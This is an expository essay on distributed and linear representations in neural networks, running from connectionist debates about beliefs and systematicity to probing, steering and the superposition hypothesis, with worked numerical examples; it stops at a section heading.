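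In the ordinary sense, a representation is distributed if a pattern over many units stands for an item and no single unit does. Such a representation can still have discrete parts, because two patterns can be as distinct as two units. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, uses a stricter definition, which identifies distribution with superposition, where the same resources represent many items at once. Suppose an output unit has two weights, 4 and 2. The input (1, 1) produces 4 + 2 = 6, and the input (1, −1) produces 4 − 2 = 2. Each weight helps store both associations.

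Van Gelder thought this definition covered virtually all the standard examples of distribution. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* objects that it doesn't always separate connectionist representations from classical, symbolic ones. The definition is also broader than the later superposition hypothesis, since the example has only as many associations as weights. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread suggest that the older term "distributed representation" may cover two different ideas, composition and superposition.

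### An argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory is a distributed network of a certain kind, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, which here means the view that beliefs don't exist. The argument has four steps.

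1. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause things. A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it alone, and if it can be at work on one occasion and idle on another.
2. Some networks have no such states. Their information is spread across the weights, their hidden units (those between input and output) don't work as symbols, and their designers offer them as models of thinking itself, not of the hardware beneath it.
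3. If a better theory contains nothing like the objects of the old one, those objects don't exist. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, but astronomers kept the planets after Copernicus.
4. So if these networks turn out to be the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs of the everyday kind.

Two of their examples show what discreteness requires. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In the second, the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact is enough to expose the lie, and we normally assume there is an answer as to which one he used.

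The conclusion is conditional. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether human memory works like this.

### The network of sixteen sentences

They built a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, and encoded each sentence as eight binary digits for the subject and eight for the predicate. Ten sentences were true, such as "dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "fish have fleas". They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

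The researchers then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and the researchers could not identify any part of the difference as encoding the fact about eggs. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature that a connectionist could describe and expect to find in other networks that stored it. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur count as a real psychological kind.

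The first network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside its training set, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks can generalise. But their codes allow a shortcut, which is to count the 1s in the predicate's code and add 4 if the subject is fish. The total is from 4 to 7 for every true sentence, including the one about eggs, and 2, 8 or 10 for every false one. "Cats have legs" has a total of 4 and "cats have scales" has a total of 2, so the shortcut gets both right as well.

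Two hidden units could compute this, one switching on at a total of 4 and the other at 8, with the output subtracting the second from the first. Finding out whether the trained network did anything similar would take further tests. If it did, it had discrete parts with exact functions, but none of them was a belief about dogs. That would support Ramsey and colleagues' claim about beliefs, but not the broader idea that distributed networks have no meaningful parts.

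### Where discreteness could hide

Some critics replied that the stored sentences might be discrete in a way that is hard to see. A computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out, and that finding such hidden sentences in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critics.

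The two-weight example shows that a distributed representation can have hidden discrete parts. Changing the weights from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 raises the answer for (1, 1) from 6 to 8 and leaves the answer for (1, −1) at 2. This edit changes only one memory, which corresponds to a direction in the space of weights rather than to either weight alone. The edit is clean because the two inputs are at right angles. But the codes for the sixteen sentences overlap and the network is nonlinear, so there may be no equally clean edit for "dogs have fur".

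Others proposed that the belief is the pattern of hidden activations, which for "dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another was inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

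The philosopher Andy Clark thought they were looking for discreteness at the wrong level. He pointed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs by the similarity of their activation patterns. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The patterns for vowels formed one large group and those for consonants another, with smaller groups inside each. Networks that started from different random weights ended with different weights but much the same groups.

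This is a good answer to the complaint that networks storing the same information have nothing in common, but it doesn't explain how a lasting belief could be idle on one occasion and active on another. Stich found the proposal clever but disagreed, in a reply to a position Clark called "dog-legged realism".

The other premises are also open to doubt. When we say that Clouseau relied on the closed hotel, we may only mean that he wouldn't have reached his conclusion if he had thought the hotel was open. That claim about what he would do in other circumstances could be true of a network without separately stored beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues admit that the premise about discarded objects calls for judgement. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the everyday theory of belief and conclude only that we had been wrong about beliefs. They replied that by his standard,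 phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Nobody has a rule for how wrong a theory can be about something before we should conclude that the thing doesn't exist, so the argument is more convincing against separately stored beliefs than against beliefs in general.

The argument also applies less to activations than to weights. Ramsey and colleagues observe that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, but one pattern can have several parts. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, the single activation (3, 4) had a colour part and a shape part.

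### Coffee without the cup

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, claimed that distributed patterns have parts of this sort, though only approximate ones. His example came from a 1984 debate in which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested finding the representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee.

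Smolensky imagined units for features such as hot liquid, burnt odour, brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid touching porcelain, and upright container with a handle. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee removes the container with a handle and leaves the rest. But brown liquid touching porcelain is specific to coffee in a cup, so the same subtraction would give a different pattern for a can, a tree or a man.

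As a made-up example, suppose four units stand for hot liquid, burnt odour, liquid touching porcelain and liquid touching metal. Hot coffee is then (1, 1, 1, 0) in the cup and (1, 1, 0, 1) in a metal can. A fixed coffee direction, (1, 1, 0, 0), captures two of the three active features in each case. Adding one atom for coffee in a cup and another for coffee in a can would make the sum exact, but the dictionary would then need a new atom for every combination of drink and container.

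Smolensky concluded that the division into coffee and cup is only approximate, because some features belong to the interaction of the two. He also concluded that the coffee part depends on its context, unlike the word "coffee", which is the same in every phrase. The coffee patterns in different contexts have a family resemblance, and their similarities account for their shared effects on later processing, so they function almost like a fixed symbol.

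How much this variation matters for additivity depends on which features later units respond to. A single coffee direction is enough if they respond only to heat and smell, but it leaves out something the network uses if they respond to contact with porcelain.

Smolensky notes that in a purely linear network, a description in terms of concepts obeys the same kind of laws as one in terms of units. In a nonlinear network this holds only roughly. Suppose coffee and cup each contribute 2 to a later unit, which subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. Either one alone produces 0, but both together produce 1, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

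### Binding words to roles

Smolensky was also answering a challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that thoughts must be structured like sentences. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. A classical theory explains this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts in different positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if connectionist networks have structured representations, they merely implement the classical theory, and if they don't, connectionists can't explain why the two abilities go together.

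A plain sum won't do. If Mary is (2, 1) and John is (1, 3), then Mary plus John is (3, 4) whoever loves whom. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, gives each role a vector too. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). To bind a name to a role, multiply each number in the name's vector by each number in the role's vector:

Mary as lover: (2×1, 2×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)

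John as loved: (1×1, 1×(−1), 3×1, 3×(−1)) = (1, −1, 3, −3)

"Mary loves John" is the sum of the two, (3, 1, 4, −2). "John loves Mary" is (3, −1, 4, 2), so the order now matters.

The names are easy to recover. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives (2, 1), which is Mary, the lover. Taking half the difference within each pair gives (1, 3), which is John, the loved one. Each number in the answer is a weighted sum of the activation, so a later unit can compute it in one step. However, the representation can require many units. Names with 100 numbers and roles with 10 need 1,000 units.

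The scheme is perfectly additive, but it has no single part for Mary. Mary as lover is (2, 2, 1, 1) and Mary as loved is (2, −2, 1, −1), which are at right angles. A fixed dictionary would need a separate atom for each, and you would need to know the binding rule to tell from the two directions that both involve Mary.

### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is "tokened whenever the second is tokened", where tokening an expression means producing an actual instance of it. For example, you can't write "Mary loves John" without writing "Mary". But when a network produces (3, 1, 4, −2), neither (2, 1) nor (2, 2, 1, 1) occurs in that vector.

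Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that these parts can't cause anything, because they aren't present in the vector. On their view, a tensor product can represent a structure without having one. Similarly, 3 is a factor of 15 but not one of its digits. Any vector can also be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so it seems arbitrary to call one set of summands its real parts.

Van Gelder responded that a classical system represents structure by stringing parts together, while a network can combine the parts without keeping separate copies of them. David Chalmers went further and claimed to have built a network that responded to the structure of sentences without first extracting their parts. It converted compressed encodings of active sentences into encodings of the matching passive ones.

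The tensor example shows how that can happen. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth numbers in (3, 1, 4, −2) gives (3, −1, 4, 2), which represents "John loves Mary". The same operation exchanges the roles for any pair of names, and it never produces a separate vector for Mary. A classicist could object that only the four numbers have causal effects and that "Mary" is just our description of them, but the same is true of the voltages in a digital computer, and classicists don't conclude that the computer's symbols have no causal role. The operation also gives us a reason to prefer the decomposition into names and roles, because it exchanges the roles and preserves the names.

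One hand-built operation doesn't establish that networks can reason this way in general. Aydede thought nobody yet knew whether processing could be properly sensitive to structure without explicit parts, and that neither answer would refute the classical theory. He argued that the theory requires structured representations and operations that respond to their structure, and that explicit parts are only one way to implement them. On his view, if the connectionist models work, they are new and interesting examples of a language of thought.

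The dispute went on for years. *On being systematically connectionist* found no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution. Requiring a separate copy of each part seems too strong for the narrower question of whether an activation has meaningful parts. If a later unit can read Mary from the sum in one step, and changing that component changes the output accordingly, it matters little whether (2, 1) also appears somewhere by itself.

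### Knowing how a knight moves

All of these proposals look for a state that stands for each item of knowledge. Daniel Dennett, in *Styles of Mental Representation*, denied that there always has to be one. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it codes for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell codes for a price, and tacitly if no part does but the system's overall organisation still makes it behave appropriately.

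Lewis Smith applied the distinction to neural networks in 2024, in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental board. The player still has to choose a move on that board, which is much the same problem. Consulting a further representation would raise the problem again, so at some point the system has to act without consulting one. A network might therefore represent the board explicitly but have no unit or direction for the rule that governs knights. A collection of circuits could produce the right moves without one.

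His other example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some judgements about a position can be read from the network. But if the program prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, its reasons may not be explicit anywhere. So even a perfect catalogue of explicit features could leave out some of what the system can do.

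One commenter wondered whether anyone could build a toy model that represents something only tacitly. The two-unit shortcut for the sixteen sentences comes close, because it classifies "dogs have fur" as true even though no part of it codes for that fact.

The two cases are harder to distinguish in a large network. A probe won't help much with the knight's rule, because the rule is the same in every game and there are no examples without it, but interventions are more promising. A knight has 336 possible moves on an empty board, counting every pair of starting and finishing squares. If the network stores these moves as separate habits, damaging one should leave most of the others intact. If they all depend on one state, a single change should affect knights across the whole board, including judgements about which pieces they threaten, without affecting bishops.

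A researcher could also vary the rule by training a network on both ordinary chess and a variant in which knights move three squares and then one, with an input that indicates which game is being played. The researcher could then patch activations from the variant into an ordinary game. If one small patch makes every knight follow the new rule, the network has an explicit state for which rule is in force. It may still carry out each rule tacitly, as the regress argument would lead us to expect. A network trained only on ordinary chess might have no such state, since its training never required one.

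Failing to find a state is weaker evidence, because the state might exist in a format that the researcher's method can't detect. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their network might have a hidden code of this kind. With AlphaZero, though, researchers can compare directly by running the neural network without the move search. If the network already rates the chosen move higher, that preference is explicit in its output. If the preference appears only after a long search, it came from the search, and a dictionary trained on the network's activations at the original position would probably miss it.

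## Are features directions that add up?

In Smolensky's example, the pattern for coffee changed slightly with its container. The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks mostly store information in a simpler way, with one fixed direction per feature whatever else is active. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as an equation. In the notation used for the seven claims, it is

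a(x) = W f(x)

This is the earlier weighted sum in shorthand, with the feature directions as the columns of W and an equals sign in place of "approximately".

The equation describes how a network stores feature values, but a stored value may be hard to recover. Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore treat linear accessibility as a separate assumption: each feature's value can be recovered as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

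### Reading, changing and lying on a line

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a concept linear.

- *Subspace*: the step from "king" to "queen", the step from "man" to "woman" and all similar steps lie along one line.
- *Measurement*: a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether the next word will be French.
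- *Intervention*: adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Changing a feature and reading it can require different vectors. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents French as (1, 0) and female as (1, 1), so a French text about a woman gives (2, 1). To turn an English text French, you add (1, 0). But a probe that reads whether a text is French, regardless of whether it is about a woman, needs weights such as (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the French vector and 0 with the female vector. These weights are 45 degrees from the French vector. Adding them to the layer would make the text less female as well as more French, because (1, −1) is twice the French vector minus the female vector.

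Trained probes can also go wrong by picking up correlated features. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French may learn to rely partly on whether a text is about men.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that researchers switch between meanings of "direction" within a single study. One well-known paper computed the difference between two average activations and called it the direction for refusing requests. The paper added this vector to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed its direction from activations, where only the line it lies on matters. Both worked, but they support different claims. Removal also depends on what counts as a right angle. In the example, removing the (1, 0) part of (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), which the probe for French scores as −1,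 although an activation with no French in it should score 0.

### Angles need a ruler

In its last step, a language model scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for the context and a vector for that word entry by entry, then adding up the results. The model's predictions depend only on these scores. As with the residual stream, you can change the coordinates of both sets of vectors together without changing any prediction.

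The angles do change, though. If we replace each activation (x, y) in the example with (x − y, y) and adjust the weights that read it to match, French is still (1, 0) but female becomes (0, 1), so the two directions are now at right angles. Saying that two features are 45 degrees apart requires choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and training on predictions alone doesn't supply one.

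Park and colleagues chose the rule that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as language and sex can. They call it the causal inner product and prove that it makes the vectors for reading and changing a concept coincide. The vectors also coincide in the example, where the probe's weights become (1, 0) in the new coordinates. Park and colleagues estimated the rule from the word vectors of the language model LLaMA-2 and reported that it reflected the concepts' meanings. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them.

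The right angles themselves are weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle. This helps explain why Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same patterns almost everywhere, including places where they shouldn't occur.

### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith separates two versions of the hypothesis in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

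Successes for the weak version do little to support the strong one, because researchers choose properties they can name and label, then apply a tool that can only find directions. If 95 out of 100 such properties are readable, that is good evidence about properties of this kind, but not about features that nobody has named or that a linear tool would miss.

The weak version is also nearly impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that any counterexample can be dismissed as not being one of the "some". They counted 447 new papers in 2025 that named the hypothesis, up from 11 in 2023, and many of these assumed it to justify a linear method. They recommend specifying the model, layer, feature, data and permitted error for each claim, which makes the claim testable but much narrower.

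Additivity has a loophole of its own. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, you can predict the activation for a blue egg from the other three:

blue cube + red egg − red cube = (−3, 4) + (3, −4) − (3, 4) = (−3, −4)

The prediction is right because the contributions of colour and shape add up. Now suppose the layer has a third number that is 1 for red cubes and 0 for everything else. The same sum gives (−3, −4, −1), but the true activation is (−3, −4, 0), so adding colour and shape no longer gives the right answer. As with coffee and cups, a defender of additivity can give red cubes their own direction, and the activations are sums again. Because directions can always be added in this way, a test can count against additivity only if the list of features is fixed in advance, or at least kept short.

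In the comments on his essay, Smith suggested that stronger versions of the hypothesis predict a set of true features that large enough sparse autoencoders converge on. At the time he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since tested a similar prediction. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger autoencoder.

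This supports fixed directions, because latents that merely reflected the size of the dictionary should have disappeared. It supports the equation less directly. Autoencoders of different sizes share a bias toward compact dictionaries, so some of the matching latents could be mixtures produced by that bias. A match also doesn't measure how much of the activation the sum leaves out.

### Word vectors

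The idea that directions have meanings became popular through word vectors, which come from older, simpler models that give each word a single list of numbers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If so, adding the same vector takes many words from male to female.

The result holds for only some relations. Researchers score a model on analogies by doing the subtraction and addition and checking whether the nearest word is the right answer. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early test and below 30% on BATS, a larger one published in 2016.

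Some relations can't work this way even in principle. If adding the same fixed step to "dog" and to "cat" gave exactly "animal" each time, "dog" and "cat" would have the same vector. A fixed step can approximate a relation like "is a kind of" only if members of the same category have similar vectors.

### Probing and steering

The evidence from language models is better, partly because researchers can change activations as well as read them. In the most instructive case, Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer in 2023 that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

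The players take turns, so a stone's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. If we write each of these as 1 or −1, colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. A linear probe can therefore find ownership in a layer but fail to find colour there. This supports the hypothesis but also makes it harder to test, because a researcher whose probe fails can always say that they looked for the wrong feature.

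Lee and colleagues also collect more recent results. In 2025 Agarwal and colleagues tested six kinds of behaviour, including refusal, flattery and truthfulness, in models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. In a model with 28 layers, both probing and steering worked best at the 15th. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied political perspective, from liberal to conservative, in three models with 7 billion parameters each, and also found that both methods worked best in the middle layers. Agreement between probing and steering is better evidence than either result alone, because a probe could easily detect a property that the network ignores, but steering with that property would have no effect.

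Linear methods sometimes fail. One commenter on Smith's essay had tested steering vectors on a large scale with collaborators, and reported that steering worked poorly for many concepts. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied when a linear map can turn a model's activation for the subject of a fact into its activation for the object. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such a map tended to work if the subject and object often occurred together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. It failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models could know these facts well.

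Most of these experiments deal with one feature at a time, so they don't test whether features add up. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by checking whether adding up attributes such as gender, age and occupation could predict the embeddings of their combinations. They then repeated the test with the attributes randomly reassigned. The real attributes predicted the embeddings better than the shuffled ones, which rules out chance, but the sum could still leave much of each embedding unexplained.

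### Why training might produce directions

The best-understood explanation concerns the last layer. A model's probability for a word is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the score is the product of the context vector and the word's vector. Taking the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = context · (queen − king)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. So anything in the context that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" has to move the context vector along one fixed direction, the difference between the two word vectors.

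This doesn't guarantee that "woman" minus "man" points the same way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how it could. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, the way models convert scores into probabilities, together with the usual training loss, encourages linear structure. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, if two models assign the same probabilities to every text, a linear property of this kind holds in both or in neither, so it would not be just an accident of one training run.

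These results apply only to the last layer, where the evidence for the hypothesis is weakest. Experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues add that researchers have most often found nonlinear representations, such as spirals for numbers, in the last layer.

Another explanation, which would cover the middle layers, is that directions are easy for later layers to read. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can read a direction in one step, while other formats need extra computation. This is plausible, but Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative. Merullo and colleagues' finding about word pairs that often occur together suggests that the training data also matter, though the evidence so far is only a correlation.

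### Networks that store by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the clearest counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units, networks that read a sequence one item at a time and update a single activation vector at each step. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with only 48 dimensions repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more repeated essentially all of them.

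The smallest networks record a symbol's position by its size. Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol by 1 and the second by 0.1. The four possible sequences are then

- AA: (1.1, 0)
- AB: (1, 0.1)
- BA: (0.1, 1)
- BB: (0, 1.1)

These points lie on one straight line in the order listed. A single cut in the middle separates sequences that start with A from those that start with B. But the second symbol alternates along the line (A, B, A, B), so no single cut can separate its values. To read the second symbol, the network outputs the first, feeds it back in and subtracts it. That leaves (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), which a single cut can separate. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

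To test this account, they changed one or more symbols in the stored activation and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tried edits based on separate directions for each position, separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or a different magnitude for each position.

| Edit assumes | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
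| Directions for positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitudes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In networks of the two smallest sizes, the linear edits almost never worked and the magnitude edits usually did, probably because these networks have limited space for separate directions. Representing thirty symbols in nine positions would take 270 distinguishable directions, but using magnitude to mark position reduces that to 30.

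This is a serious problem for the strong version, but less of one for additivity, because the stored activation is still roughly a sum, with one fixed vector for each symbol in each position. In the toy example, A in second place adds (0.1, 0) whichever symbol comes first. But the assumption that each feature has its own direction, from which a weighted sum can read it, fails. Garg and colleagues call this assumption linear accessibility.

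The effect also disappeared as the networks grew, which fits the view that large models are mostly linear. The format suits a task in which the network always reads its memory in order, and Csordás and colleagues concede that it can't serve as general storage. They argue that language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions, so the same pressure might apply, but they did not test this in transformers. Features that seem to need two numbers, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, pose a different challenge.

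### Features that multiply

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that activations also encode how features combine. "Surprise" suggests joy when paired with "birthday" and anxiety when paired with "diagnosis", so part of the activation may depend on the combination rather than on either word alone.

Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One part of the second model added a vector for each active latent, and the other multiplied pairs of latents together. Together, the two parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of that reduction, or about 1% of the original error.

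The larger, linear part of the gain is consistent with additivity. Adding an extra vector whenever a latent is active is the same as giving that latent a different atom, so most of the gain came from summing better atoms.

Claflin got a bigger improvement, 41.3%, when he trained everything together. He also put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measured how far its predictions moved from the originals. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, the linear part alone reduced this gap by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The linear part therefore already captures nearly all of what the products capture.

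He also changed one unit derived from the products and found that its effects on formal and emotional words didn't simply add up (p = 0.027). Similar changes to the linear part produced no interaction. But he had picked this unit from 7,500 because it was especially sensitive to formality and emotion, and he measured the effect on the model's output, after further nonlinear layers. This evidence is suggestive at best, and it comes from one layer of one fairly small model.

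Even if the result were clear, someone defending the claim that features add up could still add an atom for each pair that matters. With 50,000 latents, that is reasonable only if the network uses a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.25 billion possible pairs.

### Is linear readability cheap?

A more general objection is that a linear probe's ability to read a property means very little. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any set of labels on 4,000 activations, so researchers have to test it on inputs that weren't used to train it. Even on new inputs, probes can read many functions of the input from untrained random networks, including whether two given features are both present.

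By construction, the layer in the cubes and eggs example stores only colour and shape, with no separate feature for "red cube". A probe could still identify red cubes perfectly, because adding the two coordinates gives 7 for a red cube and 1, −1 and −7 for the other objects.

A useful first check is to run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how much of the probe's success depends on the network's training. But the network may not use a property that the probe can read, so, as Lee and colleagues stress, showing that it does requires an intervention. In Othello, you could change the model's activations along the probe's direction to switch one stone from "mine" to "yours", then check whether its predicted moves change to match the new board. A random change of the same size should not have that effect.

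Passing this test answers the objection about easy readability, but it doesn't establish which format the network uses. In the recurrent networks with 1,024 dimensions, edits that assumed separate directions for each position worked 100% of the time, and edits that assumed magnitudes worked 94% of the time. If Csordás and colleagues had tried only the magnitude edits, they could easily have concluded that the largest networks also used onion representations.

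## More features than dimensions: the superposition hypothesis

A layer with m dimensions has at most m directions that are all at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than m features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. The smallest recurrent networks in the experiment by Csordás and colleagues had too few dimensions to avoid overlap, so they used magnitude to mark position. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks usually still represent features as directions, even though these overlap, because most features are absent from any one input and so rarely interfere with each other.

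### What counts as superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that their dot product isn't zero, and
2. a single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set, to within a stated tolerance.

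A decoder is any rule that estimates each feature from an activation. Its score on a feature is the share of the feature's variance that it explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Superposition is called linear if a linear decoder is accurate enough, and nonlinear if only a nonlinear decoder is.

The overlap condition separates superposition from polysemanticity. The two features rotated by 45 degrees in the opening section make both neurons polysemantic, but they don't meet this condition because their directions are still at right angles. Every neuron in a layer could be polysemantic in this way without superposition. The recovery condition excludes cases where directions overlap but the feature values can't be recovered. For example, a thousand directions in a plane overlap, but no decoder could read a thousand independent values from two numbers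 of ordinary precision.

Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. For example, two features in a layer with a hundred dimensions qualify if their directions are 80 degrees apart. But angles depend on the choice of coordinates. If no direction is a weighted sum of the others, some change of coordinates puts them all at right angles. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. A useful measure of overcompleteness is therefore the number of recoverable features per dimension, which Shi and colleagues call the packing degree. The overcompleteness claim is that this number exceeds 1.

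Even this can be too easy. In the layer with the cubes and eggs, we can count red, blue, cube and egg as four features with directions (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). A red cube is then (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4). The directions for red and blue overlap, as do those for cube and egg, but a linear decoder recovers all four features perfectly: red, for example, is (x + 3)/6, where x is the first coordinate. The packing degree is 2, but only because "blue" is another name for "not red" and "egg" for "not cube". Having more features than dimensions is interesting only if the features can vary separately.

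### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case with more features than dimensions. Two independent features each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has a single number, h, which is the first feature minus the second. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | Decoder's estimates |
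|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the score for each is

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 if each feature is active 10% of the time and 0.99 if each is active 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

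The best linear decoder scores exactly one half at every p. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Each feature contributes half of it, and a linear estimate of one feature can't remove the half that comes from the other. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the signal and the interference shrink together.

The alternative is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always guess 0 for the second. This gives an average squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the decoder guesses the dropped feature's average instead of 0.

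### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions to represent amounts of red, green and blue.

If only red is present, with strength t, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving t, 0 and 0. So a plane can hold three features that a simple decoder recovers exactly, at any strength, as long as only one is present at a time.

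Mixtures are harder to decode. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The ReLU decoder returns 0.8, 0 and 0, which understates red and misses green. Because the three directions add up to zero, raising all three colours by the same amount doesn't change the activation, so (1, 0.4, 0), (1.1, 0.5, 0.1) and (1.6, 1, 0.6) all produce the same vector. But we can still recover the original mixture if we know that amounts can't be negative and that at least one colour is absent, because only (1, 0.4, 0) meets both conditions. A decoder that searches for the non-negative combination with the smallest total will find it.

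When all three colours can appear together, no decoder can recover every mixture, because some mixtures share a vector. Equal amounts of all three give (0, 0), the same vector as no colour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), has the same vector as a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3). Whether the values can be recovered therefore depends on which combinations occur, as well as on the directions and the decoder.

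### The toy model

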